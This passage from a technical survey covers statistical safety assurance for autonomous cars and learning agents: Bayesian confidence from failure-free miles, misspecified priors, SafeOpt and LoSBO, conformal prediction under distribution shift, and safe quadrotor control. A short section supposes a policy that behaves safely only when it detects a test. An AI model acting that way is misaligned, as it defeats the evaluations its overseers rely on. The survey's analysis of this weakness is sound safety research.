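| The type of error, and that each type has a rate of at least $10^{-15}$ | 1.5 billion more | about 10 trillion more |
| The type of error, but a minimum only for the total rate | Confidence never recovers | Confidence never recovers |

The right-hand column is the paper's main comparison. The middle column applies the paper's theorems to a limit of $1.09\times10^{-8}$, with a minimum total rate of $2\times10^{-15}$. A monitor that makes ten decisions a second would take 25 million hours to make 900 billion decisions, or about a year of non-stop driving by 3,000 cars.

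To explain the last row, suppose the error was a missed hazard. The assessor's stated beliefs allow a prior under which a good monitor occasionally raises false alarms but never misses a hazard. Under that prior, the miss proves that the monitor is bad, and no number of correct decisions can reverse this. If the log records only "error", the error could have been a false alarm, so the monitor could still be good.

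If each type of error has a minimum rate, a miss by a good monitor is very unlikely but possible. After 900 billion correct decisions, the limit the assessor can claim is less than 1% above the engineering target. A monitor just outside that limit makes errors almost as rarely as one that meets the target, so an error of unknown type hardly distinguishes them. But a miss could be 100,000 times as likely from the bad monitor as from the good one. Because their total error rates are so close, it takes trillions of correct decisions to offset such a miss.

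If the log contains no errors, all four of the paper's theorems require the same number of decisions, so missing information about error types matters only once an error occurs. In that case, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of error types and reporting the lowest value. With two errors, for instance, the assessor would consider two misses, two false alarms, and one of each.

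Recording the type of each error would be better, but it can be difficult. If the monitor makes the car brake, someone has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked to decide whether it was a false alarm. The scenario is hypothetical, and Salako and Muhammad describe its error targets as illustrative. The most alarming result also depends on an extreme prior, which the assessor can rule out with evidence that comparable monitors make both types of error.

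### When the software changes

Developers usually update a car's software while the car is building up its record. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor carry over part of the evidence. The assessor states a probability $\phi$ that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, and CBI again takes the worst prior consistent with this belief.

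Suppose the old version has completed the 69 million miles it needed with 90% prior confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. With $\phi=0.99$, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. With $\phi=0.8$, it needs more than 170 million, well over twice what the old version needed. The requirement is larger because the assessor's 90% prior confidence applied only to the old version, and the belief that the new one is no worse is a weaker substitute.

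A longer clean record for the old version reduces the number of miles that the new version needs, but only up to a point. After that, the record suggests that the old version was exceptionally safe, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse, so the number of miles needed starts to rise again. The same theorem applies when a car moves to another city, provided that the assessor can say how likely it is that the new roads are no more dangerous than the old ones.

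### When trials are not independent

All the results above assume that failures on different miles or decisions are independent. But failures can cluster. A car may make several mistakes in a row when the weather changes suddenly, or an early error may corrupt the software's internal state and cause more errors. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with two unknowns, the overall failure probability $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a trial fails if the previous one failed. The trials are independent if $\lambda=x$, and failures cluster if $\lambda$ is larger.

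In the extreme case of $\lambda=1$, every later test in a run has the same result as the first, so a million successes are no more informative than one. This could happen if all the tests were unusually easy, or if the procedure for checking the results missed the failures.

If an assessor even slightly suspects such dependence, more tests without a failure can lower confidence in the system. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor is 75% confident that a system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to show that it fails on at most one in 10,000. Suppose the assessor also gives a 5% probability to clustered failures. Under the worst prior, confidence rises to about 90% after 40,000 tests without a failure, but drops to 43% after 300,000. Even a system that met the stricter target would probably have failed at least once by then, so the most plausible explanation is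 that the tests could not reveal a failure. Without the 5% suspicion, confidence would be almost 100%.

For this reason, Salako and Zhao advise assessors to check before testing whether their prior confidence is high enough for the tests to achieve anything. They also find that a few isolated failures can eventually justify more confidence than no failures, because a system that fails and then recovers can't be an all-or-nothing system. Simple systems that may have no faults are a partial exception. A long clean record can't reduce confidence in them, but suspicion of clustering still limits how much confidence it can guarantee. If the assessor is 70% confident that there are no faults and has a 5% suspicion of clustering, no number of successful tests will guarantee more than about 93% confidence.

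### Systems that can recognise a test

The inference from safe tests to safe use fails if a system can tell the two apart and acts differently in each. Salako and Zhao require test cases to occur with the same probabilities as in real operation, but this is not enough if the system can detect any remaining difference. Suppose the assessor thinks that a policy is safe with probability 90%, and that with probability 10% it behaves well only when it detects a test. Both kinds pass every test, so by Bayes' rule the odds stay at nine to one, even after a million tests. The 3/n rule still bounds the failure rate in tests, but not in use. A record from real use is better evidence, but it can also mislead if the policy does harm only in a rare situation that has not yet occurred. To reduce the 10%, the assessor needs evidence other than test results, such as an inspection of how the policy makes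 its decisions.

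## What happens when the prior or the model is wrong?

With a correct prior worth 100 observations, the agent in the three-state example could guarantee a value of 5.2 after ten tries. Suppose the designer instead assigns pseudo-counts of 5, 20 and 75 to the states worth 0, 5 and 10, perhaps using records from a better-maintained machine. This prior has the same weight, but its expected value is 8.5, while the true value is 6. After ten typical observations, the posterior mean is still 8.3, and the quantile that was 5.2 under the correct prior is now 7.7. The agent therefore assigns 97% posterior probability to a false guarantee that the value is at least 7.7. It also estimates the probability of the worst state at about 7%, when the true probability is 30%.

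Data correct this error slowly. After $n$ typical observations, the posterior mean is $6+250/(100+n)$, and the safety margin subtracted from it also shrinks. By a normal approximation, the lower bound falls to 6 after about 900 observations. Even with 900 observations, about half of all datasets would give a false bound, and reducing that share to 10% takes more than 10,000. With a uniform prior, the bound from typical data was valid after ten observations.

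The ten observations do suggest that the prior is wrong, because under it the chance of three or more visits to the worst state in ten tries is only 1.6%. Statisticians call this comparison a prior predictive check. But in 38% of datasets of ten observations, the worst state comes up at most twice, and a check at the usual 5% level finds nothing wrong.

### A model class that excludes the truth

Enough data will overcome a wrong prior if the prior gives some probability to models close to the true one. If the true model is outside the class the designer considers, no amount of data will help. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the model in the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and the credible region shrinks around that model just as it would around the true one.

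For example, let the three states be the number of working backup pumps, with each working pump worth 5. The two pumps share a power supply and tend to fail together, but the designer assumes that they fail independently and that each works with the same unknown probability. The best fit is a probability of 0.6 per pump, which gives the three states probabilities of 0.16, 0.48 and 0.36 instead of the true 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The model still gives the correct expected value, 6, but it underestimates the probability that both pumps fail by about half. After 1,000 observations, the 95% credible interval for that probability runs from about 14% to 18%. If a safety constraint allows at most a 20% chance that both pumps fail, the agent will certify an action that violates it, because the true chance is 30%.

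The data contain about 300 double failures, while the model predicts 160. An engineer who checked only the average return would miss this error, because the model matches the average perfectly. The model that fits the data best overall may still get the dangerous outcomes wrong.

### Noise, dependence and missing events

A noise bound that is too small can make set-membership estimation discard the true parameter. For example, suppose the earlier system, whose next state is $\theta x+w$, is always observed at $x=1$. The agent assumes that $|w|$ never exceeds 0.1, but $w$ is really spread evenly between −0.15 and 0.15. Each observation then has a one in three chance of ruling out the true $\theta$, and later observations can't restore it. The agent can detect the error only when no parameter fits all the observations.

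| Observations | Chance that the true $\theta$ is gone | Chance that the set is empty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 5 | 87% | 54% |
| 10 | 98% | 90% |

The most dangerous period is therefore early on, when the set is wrong but not yet empty.

Methods based on Gaussian processes usually assume sub-Gaussian noise, which means large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution of a known scale. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) point out that network delays and radar measurements can break this assumption, and that the noise may depend on the setting under test. They draw samples from the noise distribution and use the largest as a bound. They need 459 samples to be 99% sure that the bound covers 99% of noise values. This requires a way to sample the real noise. The 99% also applies to each measurement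 separately, so over 100 measurements the chance that at least one exceeds its bound can reach 63%. Their error band depends on the total noise, so it may still hold after one large error, but their proof does not account for the growing chance that some measurement exceeds its bound.

Treating dependent observations as independent makes the agent overestimate how much it knows. Suppose, as an extreme case, that it records 1,000 transitions over 20 days and every transition on a given day has the same outcome. The Hoeffding ball for 1,000 observations allows a margin of about 0.52 below the estimated value. Fewer than one dataset in 10,000 would give a false bound if the observations were independent, but about a quarter of datasets do when there are only 20 independent outcomes.

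An event missing from the data distorts both the average and the estimated variance. Suppose the action in the running example also has a 1% chance of causing damage worth −1,000, so its true value is about −4. This damage often doesn't appear in 100 tries. When it doesn't appear, the average is typically 6, and the textbook 95% lower bound is 5.3 because the estimated variance also leaves out the damage. The empirical Bernstein bound remains valid because it allows for the full range of possible outcomes, but it guarantees only about −83 and requires the designer to know that a loss of 1,000 is possible. To get a useful guarantee, the designer needs outside evidence about how often such damage happens.

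### When the planner finds the model's errors

When an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high, even if each action's estimate is unbiased. Suppose ten actions are all worth 6, and the agent has tried each 100 times. On average, the highest estimate is 6.7. With 1,000 actions, it is 7.4. If the agent computes a separate 95% lower bound for each of the ten actions and reports the bound for the one with the highest estimate, that bound is above the true value 40% of the time.

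A correct prior prevents this. If it reflects that the actions differ little, the posterior pulls extreme estimates towards the average, and the number of actions no longer matters. Lobo and colleagues relied on this property when they removed the number of actions from their union bound. If the prior wrongly allows the actions to differ widely, the estimates hardly move, and the number of actions matters again.

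Planning in a learned model makes the problem worse because the planner compares so many policies. With 20 states and two actions, there are about a million deterministic ones. The planner tends to pick policies that look better than they are because of the model's errors, a problem researchers call model exploitation. A penalty for uncertainty helps if the estimated uncertainty is large wherever the model is wrong. Otherwise, the planner will favour policies that visit states where the model is too optimistic and the penalty is small. Testing the chosen policy on fresh data gives a valid bound because those data played no part in the choice, but someone has to be able to collect them safely.

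### Can a nearly correct prior still mislead?

In 2015, Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan proved that two priors can be arbitrarily close by common measures of distance and still lead to opposite conclusions if the data are precise enough. This result is known as Bayesian brittleness.

This can happen in the running example if we modify the uniform prior to give a weight of one in 100,000 to a rigged model. In this model, the ten observed outcomes were certain to occur in the order they did, and every later try leads to the state worth 0. Under the uniform prior, that sequence had a probability of 6 in a million, so the rigged model gets 62% of the posterior probability and the expected value falls from 5.8 to 2.2.

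One reply is that nobody could have written down this prior before seeing the data. If the same weight were spread equally over rigged models for all 59,049 possible sequences, the one that fits would get about 0.003% of the posterior. Another reply is to limit the ratio by which the prior can be wrong. If the right prior gives every model between half and twice the probability that the assumed one does, the odds of any claim change by at most a factor of four, so a claim with 95% posterior probability keeps at least about 83%. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed conditioning on data close to those observed instead of on the exact data. This makes the posterior less sensitive to small errors in the model, but also less certain.

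A different problem is that, whatever the true parameter is, there is some false claim about it to which the posterior will almost always give high probability. Michael Balch, Ryan Martin and Scott Ferson (2019) proved this in their false confidence theorem. The simplest such claim is that the parameter lies outside a tiny interval that actually contains it. This matters for satellite collisions because the positions that result in a collision are a tiny part of the range of possible positions, so the posterior can give high probability to a safe pass even when the satellites will collide.

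Suppose two satellites collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and the tracking error has a standard deviation of 100 metres in each of two directions. With a flat prior, the posterior probability of a collision cannot exceed 0.5%, even if the satellites are heading straight for each other. If the standard deviation were 10 metres, it could reach 39%. Worse tracking can therefore make the operator more confident that the satellites will miss. Similarly, an agent that must keep its posterior crash probability below 1% might satisfy the rule because its sensors are poor.

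A Bayesian can reply that a low probability is right for most passes because collisions are rare, and that the theorem applies only to cases in which the claim is false. This is a good answer if the prior reflects how rare collisions really are. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Tore Schweder replied that constructing a distribution with the right frequentist coverage for the quantity of interest, here the distance, can avoid the problem. The theorem also matters less for a lower bound on a return when data are plentiful, because Bayesian and frequentist bounds nearly agree.

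Another option is to use an uncertainty set. The operator can draw a 95% confidence region around the estimated position, with a radius of about 245 metres, and declare a pass safe only if no point in the region would mean a collision. This rule misses at most 5% of true collisions, but it raises an alarm for every pass with an estimated distance below 255 metres.

### Safe optimisation with an unsafe error band

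These failures are best documented in SafeOpt, a form of Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model to find a good setting in few trials. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of replaced the theoretical $\beta$, which sets the width of the error band, with a heuristic that invalidates the safety guarantee, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

To see whether it matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and, for each function, 10,000 noisy datasets of 100 points. With $\beta=2$, the band failed to contain the whole function for 27% of the datasets on average. The standard deviation across functions was larger than this average, so the band was far less reliable for some functions than for others.

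They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 such functions, with 20 measurements per run. Final performance is the quality of the setting the algorithm would choose at the end, where 100% is the best possible and 0% is the safety threshold.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 4.0% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 89% |
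| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 0.9% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82% |
| SafeOpt, norm assumed to be 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 91% |

The rows with an assumed norm use a version called Real-β-SafeOpt, which computes

$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I+\tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)+2\ln\tfrac1\delta}$$

from the measured points, the noise scale $R$ and the assumed norm bound $B$. This formula restores the guarantee if $B$ is large enough and the kernel is right. With $\delta=0.01$, unsafe runs should make up at most 1% for any function, but with $B=2.5$ they made up 13.4% for the worst one. Choosing a generous $B$ to be on the safe side is also costly, because doubling the correct norm left more than two thirds of the runs unable to explore at all.

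A wrong kernel can be just as harmful. When Fiedler and colleagues assumed a length scale four times too long, 12.6% of runs were unsafe. They also report 9.4% for the worst function, which can't be right if the average is 12.6%. Using a different type of kernel with the right length scale made little difference to performance.

Measurements can refute an assumed upper bound on the norm but can't confirm it, because the function may vary sharply between the measured points. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* that the smoothest function that passes through the data always has a norm no larger than the true one. In the earlier example of tuning a machine, the engineer assumed a norm of at most 2 and measured a score of 1.5 at the present setting. A score of 0.3 at the edge of the certified range would prove that the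 norm is at least 2.12, so the assumption was wrong. A score of 1.5 there would prove only that the norm is at least 1.58, which doesn't settle whether the assumption is right.

### Using a limit on the slope instead

LoSBO, or Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, avoids the norm altogether. After a measurement $y$ at setting $x$, it certifies $x'$ as safe if

$$y-E-L\,|x-x'|\ge h,$$

where $E$ is the largest possible noise, $L$ is the steepest possible slope and $h$ is the safety threshold. The proof takes one line. The true score at $x$ is at least $y-E$, and it can fall by at most $L|x-x'|$ on the way to $x'$. With a score of 1.5, $L=2$, $E=0.1$ and a threshold of 0, LoSBO certifies changes of up to 0.7. SafeOpt could certify only 0.27 with a noise level of 0.1. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which certified setting to try, but errors in that model affect only how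 well it explores. An engineer can therefore tune $\beta$ freely.

If both limits are correct, LoSBO is safe with certainty. In the experiments, they were correct by construction, because the researchers measured the steepest slope of each test function and added 10%. An engineer with a new machine can't do this. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) suggests deriving the slope limit from physics or a detailed simulation. This is easier than deriving a limit on a norm, since a slope has a physical meaning. But estimating the slope limit from measurements raises the same problem, because those measurements must already be safe. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it safely could.

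Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that the slope and the noise bound are usually unknown too, and that estimating the slope is about as hard as estimating the norm. They also point out that performance can change suddenly. For example, a system that multiplies its distance from equilibrium by 0.9999 at each step settles down, but one that multiplies it by 1.0001 moves ever further away. A valid slope bound $L$ would have to cover this abrupt change, which would make LoSBO very cautious even where the function is nearly flat.

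### Estimating the norm from data

Other methods try to infer the norm from the measurements and a further assumption. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) generates many random functions that fit the measurements, averages their norms, and adds a margin because the number of functions is finite. With high probability, the result is an upper bound on the true norm, provided that the true norm is no larger than the average norm over infinitely many such functions.

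The method's 2025 successor assumes instead that the true norm and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. It generates 1,000 functions and, with the paper's settings, uses roughly the 80th largest norm as the bound. A neural network's estimate can raise the bound but never lower it. The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around the measured points, so that a sharp change elsewhere does not prevent exploration in a smooth area.

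In a test on 200 functions, the bound was too low only twice, although the guarantee allowed about 20 failures. But the researchers built the test functions from randomly weighted kernel functions, much like the random functions used to compute the bound, so the assumption was close to true by design. The other experiments are more informative. The researchers trained policies for six simulated tasks, changed the simulators, and let the new method adjust the policies. It improved the reward on all six tasks without violating the constraint. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when it assumed a small norm, and mostly explored too little or stopped early when it assumed a large one. The new method also improved the controller of a real pendulum in 30 iterations without an unsafe trial.

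Tokmak and colleagues concede that their assumption in effect places a prior on the unknown function, which returns the method to the Bayesian setting. If real machines produce rougher functions than the random generator, the estimated norm will be too low, just as the wrong pseudo-counts made the agent's lower bound too high.

Wenzel and colleagues extrapolate instead. They measure the function on finer and finer grids and compute the norm of the smoothest function through each set of points. If the squared norms are 3.0, 3.5 and 3.75 as the spacing halves each time, the increases are also halving, which suggests a limit of 4 and so a norm of 2, though a finite set of grids can't prove that the trend will continue. For certain kernels, not including the squared exponential, they prove that the remaining gap shrinks at a rate determined by the function's smoothness. The function must be somewhat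 smoother than membership in the RKHS requires, and the measurements must be safe and free of noise. The method therefore suits an engineer replacing a slow computer program with a fast approximation, but not one testing settings on a real robot.

### Accepting a fixed rate of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, give up the aim of zero violations and, in return, need no assumption about the shape of the constraint function. Online conformal prediction adjusts the width of an error band according to how often it has recently failed. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a running score $\Delta$ that rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one:

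$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta\left(\text{err}_t-\alpha'\right).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments, and $\alpha'$ is slightly below the permitted violation rate $\alpha$. A higher score means a larger $\beta$. Once the score reaches 1, $\beta$ becomes infinite, and the algorithm uses only settings known to be safe from the start.

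With 50 trials, a permitted rate of 30%, $\eta=2$ and a starting score of 0, $\alpha'$ is about 0.28. An unsafe first trial raises the score to 1.45, which forces the algorithm back to a known safe setting. That safe trial lowers the score to 0.90, which gives a $\beta$ of about 1.6. Another safe trial lowers the score to 0.35 and $\beta$ to only 0.45, so the algorithm soon takes risks again. Returning to known safe settings caps the total number of violations, however wrong the Gaussian process is.

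In one simulation, the assumed length scale was three times too long. SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid all violations, had a violation rate above 30% for much of the run. SAFE-BOCP stayed below its 30% limit and reached 97.5% of the best possible score. When the kernel and the norm bound were correct, SafeOpt had no violations and did almost as well as SAFE-BOCP.

The method still requires at least one setting that is certain to be safe, and reliable feedback about whether each trial was safe. If the feedback is noisy, it needs a bound on how often large errors occur, or samples of the noise. It also can't guarantee zero violations, since even a 2% limit over 50 trials permits one. Zhang and colleagues tested it on film recommendations, where a trial counts as unsafe if a user gives the film fewer than four stars. A recommender can recover from a low rating, but in an environment with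 traps, a single violation may be irreversible.

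## What happens when the environment or the policy changes?

The assumptions an agent relies on can become false after it has gathered its data. Distribution shift is any difference between the conditions that produced the data and those in which the agent acts. Some shifts come from outside the agent, as when the weather changes, parts wear out or new users arrive. The agent causes others by changing its policy. A new policy takes it into states that the old one rarely visited, and people or other machines may react to its new behaviour.

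If the environment changes, old data can make an agent's guarantee too high. In the three-state example, an agent with 1,000 observations could guarantee a value of 5.48 when the true value was 6. Suppose wear then changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which lowers the true value to 4. If the agent keeps pooling old and new data, its guarantee typically stays too high until it has made about 13,600 new observations. If it knew that something had changed, it could discard the old data and have a valid, though weak, guarantee after ten new observations.

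### When a safety margin changes what it measures

A shift that the agent causes is harder to avoid, because using the uncertainty set as intended can cause it. Suppose a car predicts a pedestrian's path and stays at least 0.8 metres plus a safety radius $r$ from that path. The closer the car passes, the more the pedestrian deviates from the predicted path. In 90% of runs, the deviation is at most $1.1-0.2r$ metres.

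When the car plans with a cautious radius of 2 metres, the pedestrian strays at most 0.7 metres in 90% of runs. The data support a radius of 0.7 metres, but only for the policy that produced them. A car that plans with this smaller radius passes closer to the pedestrian, and the 90% limit rises to 0.96 metres. The smaller radius is then invalid, even though the pedestrian still responds to the car in the same way and the statistics were correct. More data from the old policy would not help. A model of how the pedestrian responds to every position of the car would remain valid, but designers rarely have one.

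### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the radius without a model of the pedestrian. The designer fixes a predictor and records some calibration runs that played no part in training it. Each run gets a score, here the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. With $N$ runs and a permitted failure probability $\alpha$, the radius is the $k$-th smallest score, where

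$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil.$$

With 19 runs and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 18th smallest.

The guarantee requires the calibration runs and the next run to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The next score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18. This holds even if the predictor is poor, but the radius will then be large.

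A policy update breaks exchangeability because the first 19 runs come from the old policy and the 20th from the new one. If the pedestrian reacts to a closer car, the new score is more likely to rank near the top. Online conformal prediction, which SAFE-BOCP uses, would enlarge the radius after failures, but it controls only the failure rate over time.

### Enlarging the radius before each update

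Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, add a margin before deploying each new policy. They start with a radius known to be safe, run the resulting policy $\pi_j$ many times, and compute its conformal radius $q_j$. The next radius must satisfy

$$r_{j+1}\ge q_j+L_Y\,\|\pi_{j+1}-\pi_j\|,$$

where the norm is the largest change in the control input at any step. The constant $L_Y$ bounds how far a unit change can move the other agent's path.

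This is circular, since the new policy depends on the new radius. The planner can search for the smallest radius that works, or use a bound $L_U$ on how much the plan changes per unit of radius. With $\kappa=L_YL_U$, the smallest safe choice is

$$r_{j+1}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{q_j+\kappa r_j}{1+\kappa} & \text{if } q_j\le r_j,\\[2ex]\dfrac{q_j-\kappa r_j}{1-\kappa} & \text{if } q_j>r_j.\end{cases}$$

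In the example, with $\kappa=0.3$, the radius falls from 2 to 1.0 and then to 0.92. The pedestrian's 90% limit is 0.90 when the radius is 1.0 and just under 0.92 when the radius is 0.92, so each new radius is large enough when the car first uses it.

The formula requires $\kappa<1$ because otherwise enlarging the radius could change the plan so much that the car would need an even larger radius. The proof that the radius converges requires $\kappa<1/3$, because each update multiplies the distance from the final radius by at most $2\kappa/(1-\kappa)$, apart from sampling error. This bound is 0.86 at $\kappa=0.3$ and 3 at $\kappa=0.6$.

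In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the researchers deliberately used a predictor that ignored the pedestrian's reaction. The radius settled near 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the 90% target. When they recalibrated without the extra margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds. It also collapsed when they calibrated only once. But the simulated pedestrian moves away from the car, so leaving the predicted region does not always mean a collision. In a second test, with one quadcopter flying among five others, the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1, and no method had a collision. This test used $\kappa = 0.6$, which is outside the range for which the proof guarantees convergence.

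Guaranteeing a small $\kappa$ is difficult. For the pedestrian simulation's equations, the paper's general formula gives an $L_Y$ of about 190, even if the car and the pedestrian never come within 0.8 metres of each other. By that bound, changing the car's speed by 0.01 metres per second could move the pedestrian by 1.9 metres, and $\kappa$ would be far above 1. The designer can estimate the sensitivities from data instead, but the guarantee then depends on those estimates. The method also used 1,000 runs per policy in this simulation, and a 10% failure rate allows 100 of them to fail.

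Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate repeatedly without this margin and smooth the changes in radius. Their guarantee applies only once the process has settled. It settles if a change in the radius alters the agents' behaviour so little that the next calibration changes the radius by less. They simulated vehicles crossing each other's paths, with a permitted error rate of 15% for two vehicles and 10% for three:

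| Method | Two vehicles: positions outside the set | Two vehicles: success | Three vehicles: positions outside the set | Three vehicles: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles and far too optimistic with three, so a designer cannot assume that ignoring reactions errs in a particular direction. Repeated calibration without retraining was also unstable with three vehicles. The sets appeared to settle after four rounds but started changing again in later rounds.

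### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use data from a safe policy to decide how far a new one may depart from it. The agent doesn't know how the world will respond to an action, but it knows exactly how likely each policy is to take that action. Given a safe policy $\pi_0$ and an optimised policy $\pi$, the method deploys

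$$\pi^{(b)}(a\mid x)\propto\min\left\{\pi(a\mid x),\;b\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\right\},$$

where $x$ is the situation and $b$ is a cap. A very small cap gives the safe policy and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

Suppose the safe policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, and the optimised policy reverses these shares. A cap of 1 gives each action 50%, and a cap of 3 gives B 75%. Suppose also that A violates the constraint 2% of the time, B violates it 20% of the time, and the limit on violations is 10%. The largest acceptable cap is then 0.8, which gives B 44%.

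The agent must estimate these violation rates from the safe policy's records. It weights each record by how much more or less often the capped policy would take the recorded action. At a cap of 0.8, a record of B has a weight of 4.4 and a record of A has a weight of 0.62. The agent raises the cap from its lowest value and stops before the weighted violation rate, plus an allowance for the worst possible next outcome, first exceeds the limit. If it tested every cap and picked the largest that looked safe, it would favour caps whose risk it had underestimated by chance.

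The theorem bounds the expected loss by

$$\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit, $B$ is the largest possible loss, and $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one record changes. With $\alpha=0.1$, $B=1$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, the bound is 14.5%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the practical version approximates them. It also assumes that the safe policy meets the limit and that the situations the agent faces keep the same distribution. The method therefore suits separate decisions better than driving, in which each action affects the next situation.

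The researchers tested the cap on two kinds of task. In the first, a model chose which data to learn from. The cap kept violations at the 20% limit on three datasets, and the model sometimes learned better than without it. In the second, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that resembles protein design. Without a cap, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. With limits above 60%, the capped policies slightly outperformed the uncapped one, probably because they wasted fewer trials. Such high limits are acceptable here because an infeasible proposal only wastes a trial. In a third experiment, a related method that doesn't cap the policy filtered a language model's medical answers. It kept the share of false claims within the limit and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

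### Generating data for new conditions

A cap on the policy cannot correct for changes in the environment, such as heavier traffic or fog. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) address such changes by training a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by gradually removing noise. The model learns how the movements of other road users depend on an observable quantity such as traffic density. When the density changes, the planner generates synthetic runs for the new value and uses them for conformal prediction.

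The planner enlarges the resulting radius because synthetic runs differ from real ones. For example, suppose up to 3% of runs could be completely different and the scores of the others off by 0.1 metres. For 90% coverage, the planner would take the score that 93% of synthetic runs stay below and add 0.1 metres. In simulated crowds, the method kept its coverage under several kinds of shift, while a planner calibrated once on the original data had more safety violations. The extra margin was necessary even when the synthetic data were close to the real data.

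The designer still has to know how inaccurate the generator could be and which quantity to observe. If drivers behave differently for a reason unrelated to traffic density, the generator will produce the wrong runs.

### Noticing that the model has failed

An agent can also check its assumptions while it acts. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) tested this on quadrotors learning to fly up and down without hitting the floor or ceiling. A simple model predicts the vehicle's acceleration from thrust and gravity. A Gaussian process learns the remaining error, called the disturbance, and gives a 95% interval for it at each altitude and speed.

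The method then treats flight as a game in which the disturbance always takes the worst value in its interval. It computes $V(x)$, the vehicle's smallest distance to the floor or ceiling if it starts from state $x$ and uses the best possible controls. The learning algorithm can do anything while $V$ is positive, and a safe controller takes over when $V$ reaches zero.

For example, suppose full thrust decelerates a falling vehicle at 5 m/s². A vehicle falling at 2 m/s then needs 0.4 metres to stop. If a disturbance could reduce this deceleration by up to 1.5 m/s², the vehicle may need 0.57 metres, so the safe controller takes over at that height. But if a downdraught reduces it by 3 m/s², the vehicle needs 1 metre and hits the floor.

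Recomputing $V$ can take seconds or minutes. In the meantime, the vehicle uses each new measurement to update the probability that the disturbance lies within its interval. Suppose the interval is ±2 m/s² around zero. If new measurements shift the estimate to 1 m/s² without changing its uncertainty, the probability falls from 95% to 83%. A shift to 2 m/s² lowers it to 50%. If the probability drops below a chosen threshold, the safe controller takes over and moves the vehicle towards states with a higher $V$. A threshold close to 95% causes interruptions over minor deviations, while a low one lets the vehicle fly further into a region where the model is wrong.

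Retreating can work even though the safe controller uses the same faulty model, because the proof requires the interval to be correct only along one contour of $V$ between the vehicle and the danger. If the model is wrong near the floor but right a metre above it, the vehicle can stay above that height. Checking a whole contour took a lot of computation, so the tests checked only the vehicle's current state, which gives a weaker, local guarantee.

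The researchers ran three flight tests:

- In the first, the learning algorithm started with all its settings at zero, so the vehicle went into free fall. The safe controller caught it, and within a minute the algorithm was roughly following the planned path without having crashed. This test used a fixed disturbance interval and no online check.
- In the second, the vehicle computed a new model from its first 10 seconds of data, which proved too optimistic. It then measured disturbances near the edge of the interval and repeatedly retreated from the floor. A model computed from 20 seconds of data corrected the error, and the vehicle resumed its task.
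- In the third, the researchers switched on a fan about 45 seconds into the flight. Without the online check, the vehicle repeatedly hit the floor. With it, the vehicle retreated and avoided the affected area for the rest of the flight.

The fan test is direct evidence that online checking can prevent accidents, but it compares only two flights. The airflow also grew stronger towards the floor, so the vehicle could detect a mild disturbance before reaching a dangerous one.

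### Learning intervals that can move

Once the environment has changed, the agent needs a new model. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, learn an interval for each transition probability. If a transition occurs $k$ times in $N$ new tries, each bound $p$ of its interval becomes

$$p'=\frac{n\,p+k}{n+N},$$

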